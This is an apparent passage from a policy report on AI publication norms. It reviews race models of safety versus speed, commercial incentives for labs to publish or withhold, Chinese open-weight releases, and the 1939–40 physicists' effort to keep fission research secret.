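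A team's choice of safety level s depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster for two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
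|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Public knowledge makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safe. On average it increases the risk in this case, which is the paper's best-known finding, but the result depends on enmity. When enmity (e) and the importance of skill (µ) are both 0.5, the average risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams be encouraged to share such information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

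The information in this model is only about how capable each team is, as a benchmark score might show, not the methods behind that capability. A paper that explains a method also makes the weaker team more capable. The model holds capabilities fixed, but its formula gives an indication of the effect. If the leader's paper raised its rival's capability from 0.4 to 1.2, the risk in the bottom row would rise from zero to 70%.

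One assumption does much of the work, which is that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with luck. Two states choose their safety as before, but a state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

The number m measures how far a lead, rather than luck, decides the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and almost always at m = 30. When m is low, skimping on safety does little to improve a state's chances, so even states that know they are close stay careful. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Below that, private information is more dangerous, because a state may skimp on safety in the false belief that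 it is behind.

The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union demonstrated its satellite in public, the two sides were close, and the United States hurried one into orbit four months later. These cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. The missile case also shows that a boast nobody can check is not public information in the model's sense.

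In an online summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading laboratories publish capability results and still invest in safety, which they think contradicts the 2013 model. This is a weak refutation, because the 2013 model predicts less safety when information is public, and no safety only in extreme cases. Their practical advice is more persuasive. They think revealing capabilities is probably beneficial early on, while progress is uncertain, and they warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

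Some models assume that the loser of a race can cause a disaster too. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. Publication could have the same effect, since it gives the leader's technology to groups whose precautions the leader does not control. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of a technology leader and a laggard, finds that when the two are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, which publishing can help it do.

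### Research norms and the size of the group

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models whether researchers follow a voluntary norm. The paper is about ethics guidelines, but the norm could also be to withhold dangerous results. A population of 100 researchers forms groups of N. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and either follows the norm, at a cost c, or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow it, there is a probability r that everyone in that group loses a fraction m of their endowment. Researchers then tend to copy whoever is doing better, but occasionally change their behavior at random.

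The norm spreads more easily when following it takes little sacrifice (a low c), when groups are small, when the required share of followers is low and when people believe they would lose a lot if the group failed (a high r × m). In a small group, one person's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. Secrecy is a demanding case because every member has to keep the secret. Suppose that c is 0.1, r × m is 0.5 and 80% of researchers follow the norm. In a group of three, the chance that both of the others follow it is 64%, so the expected benefit of following it is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, which is more than c. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others follow it is 13%, and the expected benefit is only about 0.07, so researchers who ignore the norm do better and others copy them.

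LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that policy should target small, decentralised groups such as individual laboratories. That advice does not apply to publication, because in their model a failure hurts only the group in which it happens, whereas a published attack method hurts people everywhere. Keeping a result secret depends on everyone who has it, and dividing them into small groups with separate agreements doesn't reduce their number.

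Their warning about combining proposals applies better to publication. People are no more likely to accept a whole package than its least acceptable part, so a norm covering one narrow class of results has a better chance than a general code of restraint. They also suggest that overstating the danger of non-cooperation may do less harm than understating it. This is harder to accept for publication, because exaggerating the danger leads to needless secrecy, which is only a small fixed cost in the model.

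### When a race becomes a dilemma

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* when racing calls for regulation. Two developers need to complete W rounds of work to win a prize B, and they share a smaller benefit b in every round. Working safely reduces a developer's payoff by c per round. Working unsafely avoids that loss and is s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a disaster and loses everything. Monitoring detects unsafe work in some rounds and removes that round's benefit.

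In one of the paper's examples the race lasts 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000. The benefit per round is 4, safety costs 1, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and monitoring catches them half the time. The probability of disaster is 0.6. Two safe developers share the prize, which comes to 50 each per round, and add 2 in benefits minus 1 in costs, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes early and takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, plus an average of 1.2 in benefits. It keeps this only 40% of the time, so it expects 0.4 × 151.2 = 60.5. The same method gives the other two payoffs:

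| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Unsafe** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both were safe than if both were unsafe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the probability of disaster produces the other games described earlier. When that probability is 0.2, two unsafe developers get 61.2 each, more than two safe developers would get, and the game is a Deadlock. When it is 0.9, a developer that is unsafe while its rival is safe gets 15.1 and would do better by being safe too, as in a stag hunt.

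Even in a stag hunt, developers can drift towards unsafe work. At p = 0.7, two safe developers have no reason to change, but in a population divided equally between the two types, unsafe developers get an average payoff of about 34 and safe ones about 26, so those who copy success tend to become unsafe. For short races with a large prize, the paper derives two general boundaries. Safety is better for everyone if p is above 1 − 1/s, and it spreads by imitation if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps between them, is unnecessary above 0.78, and does harm below 0.33 because it slows down work that was worth the risk. The range in which regulation helps is wider when there are more than two developers.

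Han and colleagues find that when the prize is distant, safe behaviour usually prevails without regulation, and regulators may even need to encourage risk-taking. This result depends on counting only the developers' welfare. In their main model, only the developer responsible for a disaster bears the loss, and in the variant with shared losses, only the racers share them. A harmful publication mostly hurts people outside the race, so a regulator that relied on the model to decide when to intervene would permit too much. The model applies best to checks before a release, because a laboratory that skips a misuse review publishes sooner, just as an unsafe developer in the model finishes sooner.

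A two-country model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND is closer to the publication game. The countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work requiring human thought, and each works at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

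A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 15, it is a coordination game, such as the stag hunt. A country should then hold back if it is at least 80% sure (12 divided by 15) that the other will. The loss c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, just as publishing a dangerous method once can be enough to cause all of its harm.

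Openness can calm this race. Suppose the leader's published work lets the other country share more of the benefits, so B rises from 40 to 60. Accelerating alone now gains only 8, and at c = 10 the prisoner's dilemma disappears. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* implied the opposite, because a closer rival made the leader take more risks. Publication can narrow the gap between what the winner and the loser get, which reduces the incentive to race. It can also narrow the gap in their abilities, which makes each small shortcut more likely to decide the winner. The calming effect is more plausible for a medical application than for a method of building better weapons, because publishing a weapons method would also raise c.

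In a repeated version of RAND's model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn from their progress until it does. If they earn more per round from mutual caution than from mutual acceleration, they can sustain caution as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result for long races. Both results suggest that restraint is hardest to maintain when the players think the end of the race is near.

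### How many competitors there are

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its budget to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

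Publication could affect both the number of firms and their resources, although this model does not treat it as a choice. Open weights let a firm enter without paying for the original training, which would add competitors. A published shortcut saves money for every firm already in the race, leaving each with more to spend. These extra resources make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms they can also reduce the danger, because firms spend part of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

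The model also offers some support for unilateral restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, because they are under less pressure. Withholding a paper would not necessarily have this effect. A laboratory can keep its results secret and continue at full speed, and its rivals may take the silence as a sign of hidden progress.

More competitors may not always mean more danger. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable, much as the least cautious laboratory determines whether a secret survives. Armstrong and colleagues also find an exception. Extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters much more than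 risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

### Openness as a choice

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each player chooses a degree of openness between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open). Opening up improves a player's own position, because outsiders fix bugs, extend the model and raise the developer's reputation, but it also helps each rival by some amount. Each player wants to maximise its lead over its best rival, or minimise its distance behind that rival, so it opens if it gains more from the community than its release adds to the position of its best rival.

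Weaker players tend to open first. A laggard's release may teach the leader very little while bringing the laggard attention and free help. The choice is more complicated for a leader. Suppose the leader stands at 100 and would gain 5 from full openness. Its nearest rival stands at 90 and would gain 3, while a third firm stands at 80 and would gain 20. If the leader must choose between fully open and fully closed, it stays closed, because openness would bring the third firm to 100 and cut the leader's lead from 10 to 5. If it can open partially, it does best at about 59% of full openness, where the third firm draws level with the second. Up to that point, helping the third firm doesn't reduce the leader's lead.

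This could explain why firms release weights but not training data, or an older model but not the newest. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that a stable outcome always exists when partial openness is possible. When openness is all or nothing, checking whether any stable outcome exists besides everyone staying closed can take an impractical amount of computation. The calculations assume that every player knows how much each release would help every other player, which no laboratory knows.

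The model has no term for misuse, but adding one would not change the players' incentives if a published attack set them all back by the same amount. Each player cares only about the difference between its own position and its best rival's, so the loss would cancel out. This is the extreme form of the rivalry described earlier (w = 1), in which mutual silence is never stable if publishing brings any private gain. The paper also measures social welfare as total scientific progress, so its model is useful for predicting who will publish but not for judging whether they should.

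### What the models leave out

In all the race models, players take more risks when winning is worth much more than losing, whether that gap takes the form of enmity, a first-mover advantage or a large final prize. In most of them, players are also more careful when they expect to bear the harm themselves. The models differ on the effects of transparency and the number of competitors. These differences come from their assumptions, since none of the models uses data on real laboratories to estimate its main quantities.

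Some players in these models differ in ability, but they rarely differ in what they stand to lose. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that one country might gain more from coming first, or be better able to push the risks onto others. The earlier example of the start-up with few customers shows why such differences matter for publication.

The models also treat a laboratory's output as one thing. *Why Open Source?* allows for partial openness but represents it as a single number, so a release at 0.5 helps a given rival half as much as a full one. In practice, papers and weights help different people, so a laboratory that wants to prevent misuse and one that wants to protect its lead could choose the same degree of openness but withhold different things.

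Few models include both firms and governments as players with their own aims. RAND's model assumes that countries direct their companies, and *To regulate or not* represents the regulator only as a fixed probability of getting caught. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest, because they consider a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed and could encourage private competitors to be more careful. But their model doesn't include publication as a choice, so it can't represent a government and a laboratory that disagree about what to release. When they disagree, a foreign rival has to guess whose decision it is observing, and a promise from the laboratory may mean little without one from the government.

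## Who gains from publishing: leading laboratories, followers and governments

In the publication game, both laboratories had the same payoffs and each gained by publishing alone (a positive b). Neither assumption fits the AI industry well. A company that sells the best model usually loses money if it explains how the model was made, while a company with few customers can gain by giving its model away. Governments count benefits that no single company receives, so their interests differ from those of both kinds of company.

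### What a leader loses and a follower gains

Firms have some selfish reasons to publish. When Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined the question, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all regularly published their AI research. Bostrom listed several ways in which a firm can profit from work it gives away:

- *A head start.* Copying an idea takes time and skill, so the originator has it to itself for a while even after publishing.
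- *Complementary assets.* The firm may own something that the idea makes more valuable. A software company can give away a program and sell technical support for it.
- *Absorptive capacity.* A firm that does original research stays able to understand and use what others discover.
- *Recruitment.* Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations.

A leader and a follower can both enjoy these benefits, but publishing costs the leader much more. Suppose a new training method earns a leader an extra $50 million a month. Rivals would need twelve months to find the method themselves but only three to copy it from a paper, so publishing costs the leader nine months of that income, or $450 million. If the paper brings recruits and outside improvements worth $100 million, b is −$350 million, and the leader doesn't publish even if the method is harmless. If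 a follower with few customers had found the method instead and earned only $2 million a month from it, publishing would cost the follower $18 million and bring the same $100 million, so b would be +$82 million. These amounts are invented, but b would still change sign if they were somewhat different.

A follower may also publish a model to hurt the leader's business. Once anyone can download a good model, customers have less reason to pay a high price for a slightly better one. The leader may then have to cut its prices, while the follower gives up little income of its own.

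Bostrom argues that openness also reduces the lead any developer can have. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the best model. Small groups gain the most, because they can win by adding one final insight to what everyone knows. In a closed field, each developer has to discover every component itself, which favours large organisations.

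Bostrom was mainly worried about safety. If a developer needs six more months to make a finished system controllable and its rivals are three months behind, it can't take that time without losing its lead. A leader can preserve the option of taking the time by keeping its methods secret, although nothing obliges it to use its lead for safety.

An American company with an advantage in both hardware and methods has no commercial reason to give up either, even if it could publish its methods and stay ahead on computing power alone. According to estimates quoted by Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, four American companies made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025. China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. Luong notes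 that training methods, infrastructure design and data mixes all affect a company's competitive position, so companies guard them as trade secrets.

### What American laboratories have stopped disclosing

Omissions like those in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) have since become normal. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems.

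*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The fall may be partly due to the 2025 index using new indicators and covering a different set of companies. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding specific facts that they had disclosed before, which a change of indicators can't explain.

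Google DeepMind was long one of the most open AI laboratories. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It also became harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

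An embargo is a compromise for the leading laboratory. DeepMind's researchers still get to publish, and Google extends its head start by six months. The embargo would also delay misuse, but its reported purpose was to keep competitors from benefiting, so it may not cover the papers most useful to criminals.

Secrecy ought to make it harder for a laboratory to hire researchers, but less so if all the leading laboratories are secretive, because a researcher who wants to work at the frontier then can't get more freedom to publish by changing employers. Nolan reports data from the firm Zeki, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, but current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons,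 including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own stock in rivals before they went public. Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret, yet it hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025 and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

Start-ups publish little too. The metascientist John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers led by 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half had never led one. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of all citations to the unicorns' papers, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it understates what they make public.

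Two researchers who commented on the study gave a commercial explanation. Nur Ahmed said that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla pointed to Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for them.

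### What American laboratories still publish

Much of what leading laboratories publish is about safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI. They found that corporate research concentrated on testing, evaluation and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies tend to disclose how their models performed in tests of ability and risk, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Such papers can reassure customers and regulators without revealing to rivals how to train a better model.

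Laboratories also publish what their models discover. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how he announced this in a tweet instead of a paper. The tweet had more than 39 million views within about a week. It advertised the model without revealing anything about how Anthropic had built it. Anthropic's attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK is a more delicate example, because the discovery itself could help an attacker.

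Commercial secrecy can also extend to other people's findings. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). A leading laboratory's incentives can therefore lead it to suppress a finding that would help the public as easily as one that would help criminals.

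### Why Chinese laboratories release their models

China's best-known laboratories have taken the opposite approach. The table lists some of the open models that Luong describes, as of March 2026.

| Laboratory | Open models | Main strengths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Mathematics and reasoning |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Many languages, images and sound |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, K2.5 | Coding and long tasks, at a low price |
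| MiniMax | M1, M2 | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 family | General use |

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to the blog Roughly Daily. The blog also quotes Ioannidis's finding that Chinese unicorns consistently published more papers than American ones. Luong counts 337 open Chinese models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022. The United States had 622, but it had even more closed models. In China, open models have outnumbered closed ones since 2023.

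The releases bring these companies several of the benefits that Bostrom described. Outside developers improve the models, and by the end of 2025 they had put more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Laboratories also avoid paying for the original training when they build on each other's models. DeepSeek used a Qwen model as the base for one of its smaller reasoning models, and ByteDance adapted another to describe videos.

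A popular free model also makes a new company visible to customers, recruits and investors. MiniMax, founded in 2021, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day. Luong treats this as a sign of investors' confidence in open models, although they may have wanted shares in any AI company.

Chinese laboratories also charge less for access to models they run themselves. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, and the two had the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. OpenAI's customers therefore had a cheaper alternative, but these figures do not show that OpenAI lowered its prices in response.

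Even these companies don't publish everything. On the transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which all released open weights, an average of 30 points, below the average for all companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release open models, averaged 81. Luong nevertheless describes China's frontier laboratories as having openly published details of their models. The two accounts are compatible because the index also covers training data, labour, computing and how people use a model. A laboratory that wants adoption has good reason to release weights that anyone can run, but little reason to explain how it assembled its data.

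### What governments gain

Luong argues that China's open models support its industry through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, laboratories release models, other developers improve them, and the next models build on those improvements. In the physical loop, factories and robotics companies adapt small open models to their own work, and that work produces data they can use to improve the models. At one factory in Guangdong, AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. Repair rates fell by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. Small models do not need the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to stop the physical loop.

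The evidence for the digital loop is stronger, because downloads and modified versions show directly that developers use one another's models, while a saving at one factory is weak evidence about a whole economy. Luong acknowledges that China's industrial data are scattered and that its data-security law limits sharing. American models also lead in the use of finished products, with 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. That figure excludes people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as users of open weights often do.

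The physical loop also shows why a government may favour openness more than its laboratories do. When a Chinese manufacturer runs Qwen on its own machines, it keeps the data and Alibaba may earn nothing, but the benefit stays in China. A government can pay for more of these benefits. Beijing subsidises access to models, and several local governments have invested in open-source AI.

Chinese officials present openness as a national strategy and a service to the world. Premier Li Qiang said in 2025 that "China's innovation is open and open-source" and offered to share the country's technology. The scholars Wang Zhe and Xue Lan argue that open models let developers try many technical paths, share abilities more easily and divide the cost of development. Baidu's chief executive has said that Chinese companies probably can't match what Google and OpenAI invest in training, but that Chinese companies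 are closer to the applications.

The Chinese government also wants to depend less on foreign technology. In the early 2000s it funded Red Flag Linux, an open operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, and its 2017 plan for AI encouraged open-source platforms. Luong does not settle whether openness is a real preference or an adaptation to a shortage of chips. The answer matters for restraint because a government that favours openness only while its companies are behind may abandon it when they catch up. Chinese policy had already begun to move towards restriction in 2026.

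The American government has also promoted open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan describes them as critical to the country's leadership in innovation. But the most profitable American models are closed, so the companies withhold more than their government would like.

### Leaders that release and followers that stay closed

OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models but kept their main commercial models closed, so they only partly depart from the pattern of leaders withholding and followers releasing. OpenAI released no open weights for years after GPT-2, then put out two open-weight models in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". Google's open-weight Gemma 4 uses the same research and training infrastructure as its closed Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind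 had to return to its startup roots*. Both companies could attract developers with their open models while still charging for the better ones.

OpenAI's release followed DeepSeek's success with R1, and the order might matter because a follower's release can give the leader a reason to publish too. On the earlier figures, once a rival has published an equivalent method, the leader can no longer earn its extra $50 million a month by staying silent. If its own paper would still bring recruits and improvements worth $100 million, the leader now gains by publishing.

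The chipmaker Nvidia is a leader that profits from openness differently. In March 2026 it released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model designed to run on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia can give the model away because its users need chips, which are the complementary asset in Bostrom's terms.

Google is also a follower that stays closed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models were not competitive with the best American ones, yet the company did not open its main model. Gemini had about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, so Google had a large business to protect even when it was behind. The size of the business a company has to protect is a better predictor of what it will withhold than its position in the race.

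Meta was the most prominent American company to release open weights, through its Llama models. In April 2025 it withheld Behemoth, the most powerful version of Llama 4, and reports later that year indicated that its next main model would be closed. Luong attributes the change partly to concern that Chinese laboratories, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their progress. This fits the model in *Why Open Source?*, in which a company stops releasing models openly when a release helps its best rival more than itself.

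### Where the collective action problem remains

An agreement among the leading American companies to hide their best training methods would mostly require what they already do for profit. The incentives are different for followers and for dangerous results that nobody can sell:

| Type of result | Company with a large business to protect | Follower with few customers |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable and dangerous, such as a training method that greatly improves hacking | Withholds for profit | May gain by releasing it |
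| Dangerous but hard to sell, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards | May gain credit by publishing | May gain credit by publishing |

Like the start-up described earlier, a follower with a valuable and dangerous result has little to lose if others misuse it. Its release can also do more harm than a paper would, because a company that wants people to use its model gives away a working version, including any dangerous abilities it has failed to remove.

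A leading laboratory that withholds research for profit gives only limited protection against misuse. It hides the training method but sells access to the model, so criminals may be able to rent an ability that rivals can't copy. The laboratory can monitor its customers and block some of them, which is impossible once the weights are public. But keeping the method secret earns the same profit whether or not it does this, so monitoring and blocking depend on its own rules and the law.

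Results with little commercial value are a problem for every laboratory. A company has a commercial reason to hide a flaw in its own product, but much less reason to hide an attack that works on everyone's models. Publishing the attack brings credit and may help others build a defence. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, but an attack on safeguards is a hard case for that rule. Researchers who discover such attacks often work on safety, where companies still publish most freely.

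## The nuclear physicists' attempt at voluntary secrecy, 1939–1940

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade laboratories in several countries to withhold research that could lead to an atomic bomb. The problem was much the same as in the publication game, because each group could win credit by publishing and Germany would learn from a single paper. The attempt collapsed within weeks. A year later American physicists tried again and succeeded, although no law required them to withhold their work.

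### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted nuclear secrecy before anyone knew how to release nuclear energy. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy on principle and thought, correctly at the time, that his ideas for a chain reaction were unworkable.

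In December 1938 German chemists found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. This could start a growing chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb, but only if each split released enough new neutrons to cause more than one further split.

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted the work kept secret. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if you might die of it. Rabi's point was about expected harm, which is h in the publication game.

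On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. Szilard warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments" and promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

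Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, so the secret depended on one agreement between two groups. Neither group knew this, because the French and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question.

### Why the French refused

Columbia's physicists had found the neutrons too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for delaying publication. Fermi thought scientists had a moral duty to publish, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers.

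When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released in each fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also thought that continued American silence would force Joliot to cooperate, since Joliot could not read the Americans' results while they could read his. Silence could have this effect only if Joliot needed the American results more than he wanted to publish his own.

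On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

The plan won support quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and Szilard's circle also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

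Joliot's team answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported neutrons from the Carnegie group's uranium. Szilard explained that those neutrons were a harmless side effect, released some seconds after the nucleus split. But a second press report had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie work, so the French had probably read that Americans had made the discovery first. Joliot cabled back that he favored publishing at once.

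In a letter of 19 April Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but said it would be effective only if it included every laboratory likely to study the question. A player in a stag hunt who didn't trust the others enough would answer the same way. His team's later recollections, which Weart collected, are less clear-cut. The team members could scarcely believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They feared losing both the credit and the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that a bomb was many years away and that privately circulated papers would reach Germany anyway.

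Because of these last beliefs, the French thought silence would prevent less harm, and the prospect of funding gave them more to gain by publishing. They may therefore have been in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would have published even if Columbia had reliably promised to stay silent. The evidence can't settle this, because nobody offered Joliot a pact that he believed would hold.

George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, did not know how many others had agreed to the plan, and he concluded that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard later recalled a second misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew Columbia's results and took this as proof of a leak, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

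On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed in both countries.

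Silence would probably have delayed the German programme rather than prevented it. German scientists had discovered fission themselves, and Weart lists groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union that all realised within about nine months that a reactor was possible with the right materials. None of them published that conclusion in that time, so they clearly reached it independently.

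### How secrecy took hold in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, continued to publish. In February 1940 Szilard sent a paper of his own on reactors to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Recognising that withholding work hurt people at the start of their careers, he suggested that the government add to their salaries. A government committee on uranium did little, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

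In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard his paper on uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner predicted that a reactor would turn some of it into a new element that could also undergo fission. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, falsely implying that an official scheme was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

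On 15 June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of Turner's route. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

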